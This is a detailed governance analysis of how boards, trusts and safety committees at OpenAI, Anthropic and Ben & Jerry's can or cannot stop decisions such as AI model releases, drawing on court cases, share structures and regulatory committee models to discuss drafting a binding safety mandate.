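The Foundation owns a stake in the PBC worth roughly $200 billion in September 2026 and holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays off if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this financial interest could bias the committee toward speed. The committee cannot legally consider the Foundation's financial gain in a safety decision, but its members know that caution could cost the Foundation money for its charitable work.

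The committee also appears to have little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

The company runs the tests and the committee reviews them. Most board committees work this way, but it leaves the committee dependent on the people whose work it reviews. Under the memorandum, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the board can give the committee its own experts whenever it chooses.

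### What remains to be decided or published

*Musk v. Altman*, in which Kolter and Taylor testified, leaves open the main legal questions about the committee, namely whether it can enforce its approval right and whether the mission-only clause is valid. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case also left the 2025 structure in place. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N shares and that the PBC had not amended its certificate. The memorandum reserves the attorney general's rights in any other litigation, so Bonta can still bring his own claims.

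The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026, but the first was due soon after. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what staff the committee had and how OpenAI defines safety and security. The memorandum does not require that much detail.

A stock offering might reveal more about the committee's power. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for one, and the filing was confidential, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Before it sells shares to the public, a company must normally publish a registration statement that includes its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and material contracts. These could include the contract behind the committee's approval right, although OpenAI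 might redact parts of it or argue that it is not material.

Listing the shares would also lower the minimum holding that stockholders must own to sue over the balancing duty. At the PBC's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that minimum would fall from about $17 billion of shares to $2 million.

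## Does Anthropic's trust control safety decisions or only who sits on the board?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors, but it has no known power to approve or block a model's release. Trustees who want to stop a launch have to persuade the directors or replace them. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself, but it doesn't choose the directors who set its mandate.

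### Trustees with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", a form allowed by Delaware law in which trustees pursue a goal rather than look after property for particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its goal mirrors the company's own, which is to combine profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust has seats for five trustees, and according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its terms are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

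Anthropic picked the first trustees. The sitting trustees now choose new ones, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, and each serves a one-year term. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
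- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That is a fair description of the four trustees' careers, so they will probably need technical advice before they challenge a launch.

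The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. These shares first let them elect one of five directors, then gradually more. By early October 2026, they had the right to fill four of the seven seats, according to the LessWrong user loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those seats, and the fourth was vacant.

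### Notice and information, but no veto over a release

The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. An earlier version of the certificate of incorporation required five calendar days' notice for such a share transfer, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on the blog AI Lab Watch. An ordinary release may not trigger the notice, because offering a model to customers is different from handing it to another organization.

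A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right should normally cover test results for a new model, and the trustees could also ask for money to hire outside testers.

None of these rights lets the trustees approve or refuse a release. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions, but it appeared four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement for its stock offering. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy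 or day-to-day management. The most likely explanation is that the trust can block decisions through the directors it elects and can refuse changes to its own shares.

Anthropic has given the release decision to its executives. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays the same role as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model was safe to deploy. They had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before acting on it, which gave the trustees advance notice but no vote. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder.

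### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

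The table follows the description in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with details from Lichtenberg.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
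| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. The founders' share controls almost every stockholder vote, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control, and new stock cannot dilute it. Anthropic justified this by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

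If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their voting share is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders lose this share if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's voting share has no expiry date.

Suppose Anthropic's trust-elected directors created a safety committee with authority to refuse releases. Unless the certificate prevents it, the founders could use their majority to pass a bylaw that abolished the committee, as Conrad Black did in *Hollinger*, or one that required five or six directors to agree before the board could hold back a model. The trust could ask a court to strike down the bylaw as an attack on its Class T rights, but it would need evidence of improper motive or a clear conflict with the certificate.

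### Electing directors without directing them

Under Delaware law, every director owes the same duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, no matter who put them on the board, so a director elected by the trust does not work for the trust. In the 2013 *Trados* decision, Vice Chancellor Laster applied this rule to directors whom venture capital funds had placed on a software company's board, holding that they could not simply serve the funds' interest in a quick sale.

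Hastings therefore has the same legal duties as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose seat ordinary stockholders fill. Both owe the balancing duty that applies to directors of a public benefit corporation, and neither has a special duty to favor safety. If the trustees object to a launch and the directors they chose disagree after studying the evidence, those directors are entitled to let it go ahead. They would breach their duties if they voted against their own judgment just to please the trustees.

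After *Abercrombie*, the trustees cannot safely make candidates promise their votes in advance. They can ask candidates how they think about risk, choose cautious people, give them information, decline to re-elect them, and remove a director whose judgment they no longer trust.

Removing directors carries some legal risk for the trust. Because the trust elects most of the board, it may count as a controlling stockholder, with the same duties under *Sears Hometown* as the OpenAI Foundation. Trustees who removed two directors because of alarming test results would probably satisfy those duties, but acting on a rumor would be legally riskier.

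### How long it would take to stop a launch

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a disputed model next week and the trustees want to hold it back. The table's times are rough estimates based on Delaware's default rules and the trust's record.

| Step | What it takes | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn of the danger | A notice, a request for test results or a tip | Hours to weeks |
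| They make their case to the directors | A meeting or a written warning | A day or more |
| The board orders management to wait | Four votes, if all seven directors attend | A day to a week |
| The trustees replace directors who refuse | A decision by the trust as the only Class T holder | Hours to remove, perhaps months to replace |
| The new board votes | Time for new directors to study the evidence | Days to weeks |

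The third step depends on whether the trustees have filled the vacant seat. Once they do, the trust's four directors can form a quorum and outvote the other three. Until then, the trust's three directors can at best tie with the others, and a tied motion to hold back the model fails. The September 2026 certificate also let the chief executive break ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

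The trust has been slow to use its main power. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce one, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty more than four months later. The trust can remove a director almost instantly, because Delaware law normally lets a sole holder act by signing a written consent instead of calling a meeting. But removal alone does not help much. If one of the trust's four directors favors the launch and the trustees remove that director, the vote ties three to three and the launch goes ahead.

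The trust could stop a release planned for next week if its directors already agreed with it, but probably not if it had to find new ones. Trustees who want a credible threat of replacing directors should keep a list of candidates who understand the technology and have already agreed to serve. Better still, before any launch is in dispute, they could ask their directors to set up a safety committee or require a board vote for every major model release. Winning a dispute after the release would still have some value, but it would not undo harm from the first weeks.

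### Who can take the trust's power away

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers, all available from the start: the trustees and the stockholders could agree, the trustees and the directors could agree (but only until the trust gained its board majority), or a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. They called the last option "a kind of failsafe" that protects investors, and the required supermajority was to grow over time.

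AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate from Delaware and found the 2024 thresholds. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all general votes | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes of three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |

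Either route also needed the support of 75% of the board. On a seven-member board that means six directors, so two directors loyal to the trust could block the change. This is much stronger protection than the investor supermajority alone would provide.

The September 2026 certificate is also hard to reconcile with a failsafe that works without the trustees. Loops found that it gave other stockholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's own consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Similarly, Delaware's default rule in section 242(b)(2) gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. Loops concluded that the means of dismantling the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. The trustees may, for instance, have agreed in advance to give way if enough stockholders vote against them.

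The public offering changed whose votes can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October S-1, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Popular AI adds that the employees' Class E shares vote on specified protections, presumably including the trust's. The older percentages are no longer reliable because they relied on separate votes of preferred stockholders whom the five-class structure leaves out. The certificate and the trust agreement set the terms that bind Anthropic, and they prevail over any description in a prospectus.

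The company and some long-standing groups of stockholders can also sue to enforce the trust's terms. AI Lab Watch first suspected that this gave investors a hidden way to influence the trust. Its author later commented on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that they had been told this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. That seems right, since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue.

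### A weak trust or a durable one

Critics see the exit as proof that the trust is weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The offering strengthens this objection in one respect, because the people who can now overrule the trust also run the company. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still have about $4 billion, so they have a large personal interest in successful launches.

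The same facts support an argument that the override makes the trust more durable. Investors who put billions of dollars into a company are more likely to accept trustees they did not choose if someone can overrule those trustees in an emergency. The override also partly answers Jesse Fried's complaint to Fortune (2026) about boards whose members owners cannot easily remove. Because an override needs broad support, trustees who explain a refusal well have a good chance of avoiding one. They would need to convince employees in particular, many of whom know the test results better than any outside investor.

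The employees' role could help or hinder safety. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than its investors do, but many of them presumably own shares, and they work for the founders who would ask for their votes. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

The durability argument is the better one for a trust that wants to shape the company over many years. An override is public, slow and embarrassing, so the founders are unlikely to attempt one over a single delayed model. But a durable trust can still have little influence over releases, since its directors may disagree with it and the replacements it appoints may arrive too late. Its power should grow as founders leave, because the Class F share will eventually lapse while the trust keeps its majority. This will help little if the most dangerous releases come in the next few years, while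 the founders are still there.

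## What happened when mission boards used their powers against owners?

Two boards have openly fought to put a company's mission ahead of its investors, and both lost. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had wide formal authority, but a court ruled in August 2026 that they could not sue on the company's behalf to enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board reinstated him within days because almost the entire staff threatened to leave.

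### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 through a subsidiary called Conopco. Ben & Jerry's had long campaigned for progressive causes, and Unilever agreed to let an independent board look after that work. The merger agreement, which co-founder Cohen (2022) later gave to a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, divided power as the table shows.

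| Matter | Who had the final say |
|---|---|
| The social mission | The board, which had "primary responsibility" |
| The brand | The board, which could block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark |
| The annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides could not agree |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting directors in good faith |
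| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The merger agreement gave independent directors seven of the eleven board seats, and Fried and Reiter count nine under the articles of incorporation that followed. These directors chose their own successors. Unilever was the only stockholder, but it had unusually little control over the board's membership for a parent company. It had to elect the independent directors' nominees, and it could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing.

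The agreement gave the directors weaker powers over the business than over their own seats. Their brand veto covered actions by the chief executive but did not mention actions by Unilever itself. Under section 9.07, only the parties could enforce the agreement, apart from a list of exceptions. Individual directors could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors, but no exception covered the clauses on the social mission or the brand. Ben & Jerry's was a party and could sue over those clauses, but Unilever owned the company and appointed its chief executive.

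The contract let two directors sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, over only a few promises, such as those on jobs and wages and on a fund for socially minded suppliers. Food Online (2000) described the right more broadly, reporting that the directors could sue if Unilever violated the agreement.

### The Israeli licence

For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 to drop a plan to close the company's plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors sometimes considered suing but did not.

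In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, but Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing to sell there while he sold in Israel. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

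It is unclear whether the board had authority over this decision. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not. The agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which they read as covering matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and the articles called that mission "nonpartisan". In Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the directors and their allies answer that the company had campaigned on war and peace since the 1980s. They add that a licensing agreement from the time of the merger let the board keep the brand out of countries with serious human rights abuses. Both readings are plausible, and the parties settled before a court decided the question.

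Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to Zinger, who could then sell the ice cream there permanently without renewing his licence. The sale settled a lawsuit Zinger brought, according to the law blog Legal Insurrection's *Ben & Jerry's Case* (2022). He received the right to use the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic, but not in English.

Ben & Jerry's board sued on 5 July 2022, arguing that the sale broke the merger agreement. The sale had closed by the time Judge Andrew Carter heard the board's request for an injunction in August. He refused the request because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (DiNapoli and Stempel, 2022). Ben & Jerry's feared that Zinger might market products with messages contrary to the company's values, but Carter called this harm "too speculative", according to Food Dive.

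The parties had agreed in a clause of the merger agreement that any breach would cause irreparable damage, but Carter still wanted evidence of harm. A safety committee with a similar clause should therefore expect to have to prove the harm a release would cause before it happens.

The two sides settled in December 2022. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, including over public statements about the social mission. It also agreed to pay $5 million to organizations that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, and $20 million over ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

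### The right that failed

The directors sued again in November 2024, less than two years after the earlier dispute ended, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added claims that it had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily.

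In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Within days, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service and a code of conduct that directors had to sign. Mittal lost her seat at once, and six of the eight board members eventually left.

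The merger agreement barred the owner from removing these directors without a written request from most of them, and nobody had made one. Magnum says it removed no one and only applied lawful eligibility rules. It describes the changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The directors reply that a disqualification counts as a removal if it has the same effect. Their argument is stronger, because a ban on removing directors protects them very little if the owner can rewrite the qualifications for the job.

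On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him conceding that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. But the agreement contained an exhaustive list of the board's powers, which did not include suing for the company.

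The directors had warned that this reading would make their rights illusory, because if Unilever broke the agreement, only Unilever or a chief executive it had chosen could object. They described the result fairly, but their legal argument was weak because the parties had specified who could enforce which clause and had left the mission and the brand off the list.

The board's authority over the mission therefore failed because no one could enforce it. Castel could dismiss those claims without deciding whether Unilever had been entitled to block the statements. Section 9.07 does let individual directors enforce the protection of their seats, and that protection has held up better so far. Castel allowed them to challenge the new eligibility rules, and to sue in their own right over $2.5 million and $2 million that Unilever allegedly failed to pay under the settlement.

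In late August the company began filling the empty seats by naming three new independent directors, and it signaled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly. If the former directors win their claim, the court may have to decide who belongs on the board.

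Magnum filed counterclaims on 4 September, alleging that Mittal breached her fiduciary duties. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), the company accuses her of abusive conduct and of channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call this a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, and she has brought a separate defamation suit in San Francisco. In mid-September 2026, the counterclaims and the directors' surviving claims were still pending.

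None of this binds a Delaware court. New York law governs the merger agreement, and Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont close corporation whose board has only limited powers. But any mission body can face the same problem if the company it supervises has to bring the lawsuit.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, as now, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, and the company's investors could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman without needing to go to court, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it.

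Altman's dismissal took effect immediately, and no investor could vote to reverse it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter. The directors could lawfully have let them go, but the company would have had hardly anyone left to run its models or develop new ones, and the investors' stake might have become almost worthless. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left.

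The board gave way even though it still had all its legal powers. The threat to resign worked because the company's value depended on its staff, and Microsoft had offered to hire them as a group. A contract could not easily have prevented this. The directors might have done better if they had explained their reasons in more detail and won over some senior staff before acting.

A safety committee that delays a model would probably face less resistance. Employees may quit over the dismissal of a popular chief executive but not over a three-month wait, especially if some share the committee's concerns. The chair of OpenAI's current committee reported no pushback to its delays. The pressure would grow if the committee blocked a model the company depended on financially, or blocked one model after another.

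### Can a mission board do too much?

Fried and Reiter use the two cases to warn more generally about "self-appointed mission guardians", directors who choose their own successors and can override investors. They argue that such guardians answer to nobody and have goals too open-ended for a company to reward them for good results. The guardians may therefore both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter propose letting a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's original design allowed.

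Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but the result was a permanent seller there that they could not control. At OpenAI, the directors who had distrusted Altman lost their seats, and he kept his job. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies.

The more common worry is that such boards will do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that companies with a social mission tend to drift toward profit. As Fried and Reiter summarize it, the note describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders", who care more about profit than about the mission, and concludes that the drift may be "inevitable". A board that depends on investors for money, a partner for computers and employees for goodwill may give in to all three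 without an open fight.

The events at OpenAI fit both theories. The dismissal supports the claim that guardians can overreach, and its reversal supports the claim that they yield to people with money at stake. The amoral drift account explains the outcome better, since employees and a business partner forced the board to retreat even though they had no legal right to. But it doesn't explain why the directors took such a risk. Fried and Reiter's point that the directors bore little of the cost may be part of the explanation.

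### How far the evidence goes

There is little evidence for either theory. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with guardians of this kind, and Anthropic's had not faced a comparable test when they wrote. They exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey, where the missions of the controlling foundation and trust largely agree with investors' interests. They also exclude companies such as Patagonia and Bosch, which have a controlling mission body but no outside investors. These exclusions make sense for a study of sharp conflicts, but they remove most of the companies where a mission body has worked well.

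The sample may also undercount successes, because a board's private wins leave less evidence than public defeats, which produce lawsuits and headlines. Ben & Jerry's had about twenty years of private compromise before 2021, and if the Waterbury account is right, the board saved a factory during that time. The arrangement worked for two decades before it collapsed, so it is hard to call it simply a failure.

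The harm to investors is visible but hard to measure. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, and that several American states sold holdings worth almost $1 billion. The boycott clearly caused the states' sales, but how much it contributed to the fall in value is much less clear, because Unilever was also struggling with rising costs, and its unpopular offers for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business became public in January 2022.

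The Ben & Jerry's directors failed to get what they wanted, but calling the result the "opposite of their mission" is too strong. If the board had done nothing in 2021, Zinger would have gone on selling in the West Bank anyway. The directors lost the chance to refuse a later renewal, but Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licensed those sales, and the settlement promised money for causes the board supported.

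For OpenAI, even the board's motive is disputed. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason for Altman's dismissal, but WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a loss of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. Fried told Gioino that he was not accusing the directors of doing the wrong thing, only saying that safety overall seemed to have suffered. Nobody can compare today's OpenAI with what it would have become if the board had kept Altman or had refused to reinstate him.

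Fried also discloses in the paper that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes it discusses. He does not name the dispute or the side that hired him. His involvement is a reason to check his account of contested facts, such as the scope of the Ben & Jerry's mission, against the directors' own filings, though it does not make his argument wrong, and much of the paper rests on public documents.

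A reversed decision can still change how a company behaves. Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee, perhaps partly to restore confidence in its oversight. The company also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Executives at other AI companies have learned that a mission board might use its powers, and directors have seen what can happen when they do so without staff support.

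## What would a committee's mandate have to say to be binding?

A binding mandate must forbid the company from releasing a model until the committee approves it. It must also prevent directors from changing that rule. Drafters can borrow from other fields where regulation gives some committees powers that their institutions cannot take away.

### Committees with powers set by regulation

With a few exceptions, a company needs an audit committee of independent directors to list its shares on a US exchange. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 10A-3, published in the eCFR as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, makes this committee "directly responsible" for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide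 whatever funding the committee considers appropriate. An exchange must delist a company that breaks the rule and does not fix the problem.

An AI developer that copied this rule would let its safety committee choose the outside testers, set their budget and receive their results directly. If management and the testers disagreed about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the committee would settle the question. The committee would then depend much less on management for its evidence, but it would still have no power to stop a release. (The audit rule bars members from taking consulting fees from the company, but it lets them sit on an affiliate's board too. OpenAI's overlapping directors would not fail it for that reason alone.)

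Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), the Federal Reserve requires bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk committee. At those with at least $100 billion, according to the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, the committee's only job is to approve the risk policies. Its chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years. The chief risk officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Senior management still approves individual products.

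At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework. Under the banking model, the safety committee would have to approve those changes, and the head of safety would report to both the committee and the chief executive. Executives would still decide whether a particular model met the policy.

Research ethics committees come closest to having a real veto. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials can reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they "may not approve the research" if the IRB has not. The eCFR's *Review by institution* applies the same rule to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would need both the committee and management to approve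 a release, and neither could overrule the other's refusal.

These committees get their power from outside the institution, so a board cannot remove that power by resolution. An AI company can copy the rules into its own documents, but it then has to protect them itself. California's SB 53 helps a little, because a large developer that puts the two-approval rule in its published safety framework must follow the rule until it changes the framework.

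### Which decisions need approval

A committee can lose its influence if the company never asks for its view. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). A mandate should therefore list the decisions that management must bring to the committee.

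The exact words of a veto can decide whether it applies. Stream TV Networks' certificate of incorporation required a vote of the Class B stockholders before any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all its assets. After the company defaulted on its loans in 2020, a committee of two outside directors, with the board's full authority to resolve the company's debts, agreed to transfer all its assets to a new company set up by the lenders. The Court of Chancery upheld the deal, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Valihura (2022), in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.*, held that the transfer was a "disposition", so the Class B stockholders had to approve it. Both sides had agreed that it was neither a sale nor a lease, so the stockholders would have had no veto without the words "other disposition".

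A safety veto that covers only a "release" is similarly weak, because the company might license the model to a partner, give a few large customers early access, or transfer it to a subsidiary that the mandate does not mention. A better clause would cover any way the company or a subsidiary makes the model available to outsiders. If the committee is also meant to control dangerous tests or internal use, the mandate must list them explicitly.

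The mandate also needs a threshold, or the committee will have to approve every minor software update. It could cover models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, plus any model that shows a listed dangerous ability. The committee should decide borderline cases, because management could otherwise avoid review by calling a new model an update.

### Silence, deadlines and emergencies

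A binding mandate would have to say whether silence counts as approval or refusal when the committee receives test results and doesn't respond. Management could exploit a rule of approval by sending an incomplete file and waiting, but a rule of refusal would let members block a release without giving a reason or recording a vote. Under the IRB rule, silence counts as refusal, which is the safer choice when a release may be impossible to undo.

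Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or voting threshold can bias an ethics board toward inaction. That inaction delays a model's release if the board's silence counts as refusal, but allows it if silence counts as approval.

The mandate can limit delay by setting deadlines. The committee might have two days to list the information it needs and ten working days to vote once it has everything, with one possible extension. If it still hasn't voted, the question could go to the full board, with the model on hold until the directors decide.

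The notice period for meetings has to fit that timetable. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram, required eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings. Remote meetings required two days' notice, or less in an imminent emergency. A safety committee that needed eight weeks' notice would meet too late for many launches.

Research rules also have a narrow emergency exception. According to the eCFR, researchers can change an approved study without the IRB's approval only when necessary "to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". A similar clause would let an AI company withdraw or restrict a model at once and tell the committee afterward. It could also allow an urgent security fix, provided the committee reviewed it within a few days.

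### Information and staff

The committee needs the full test results, access to the model itself and private conversations with the people who tested it. Management's summary is a poor substitute, because the committee can't tell what it leaves out. The mandate can copy the audit rule on advisers and funding, and the banking rule that has the chief risk officer report directly to the committee. It could also require the committee's consent before the company dismisses the head of safety testing.

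Members also need time. Axon's ethics board officially met only twice a year, with informal contact in between, which would not be enough for a committee that has to judge every major model. The mandate should therefore state how many days members must be available and set their pay accordingly.

### Choosing and removing members

Directors who want a release but cannot replace the committee's members could still add two seats and fill them with supporters of the release. That would turn a 2–1 vote for a hold into a 3–2 vote against it. The mandate should therefore fix the number of seats and the length of members' terms. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the substance of the member's decisions.

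Delaware's default quorum rule leaves another gap. Section 141(c)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, bases a committee's quorum on the directors "then serving" on it. If the two members who voted for a hold leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining member can approve the release alone. The mandate can prevent this by requiring at least two votes for any approval, however many members remain. It can also name alternates so the company doesn't have to choose a replacement during a dispute.

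### Overriding a hold and going to court

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could overrule its ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. If two of three committee members voted for a hold, lifting it would take two-thirds of the board of directors, or five of seven directors. This gives more weight to a committee whose members agree. But only a unanimous board of directors could overrule a unanimous committee, and if the committee's members are directors, they would have to vote against their own decision. A fixed number, such as five of seven, is probably more practical.

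The mandate should also say what the company must disclose about an override. It could require the company to publish the committee's objection, the directors' reasons and the names of those who voted for release at least ten days before the launch. The company could withhold details that would help someone misuse the model. Publication would give regulators, investors and employees time to respond, though it would not stop a determined board.

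The mandate also has to name someone who can enforce it, or it may fail as the Ben & Jerry's agreement did. The right to sue should belong to a named director, a stockholder or an outside organization, and the company should agree to pay the legal costs. If whoever can sue has a good chance of winning an injunction, Schuett and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing contractual liability as the worst legal consequence of ignoring an ethics board.

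### One hold under three designs

In a hypothetical company with seven directors, three form the safety committee. The committee votes 2 to 1 to hold back a model. The dissenting member and three of the four directors outside the committee want to release it, so the full board favors release by 4 to 3.

If the committee only advises, the chief executive can release the model that afternoon without a board vote. The committee's majority could ask the board to intervene, but a motion to stop the release would fail 4 to 3. Nobody could ask a court to enforce the hold itself. A stockholder could later sue over the directors' duty of oversight, and California's attorney general could act if the release violated the company's published framework.

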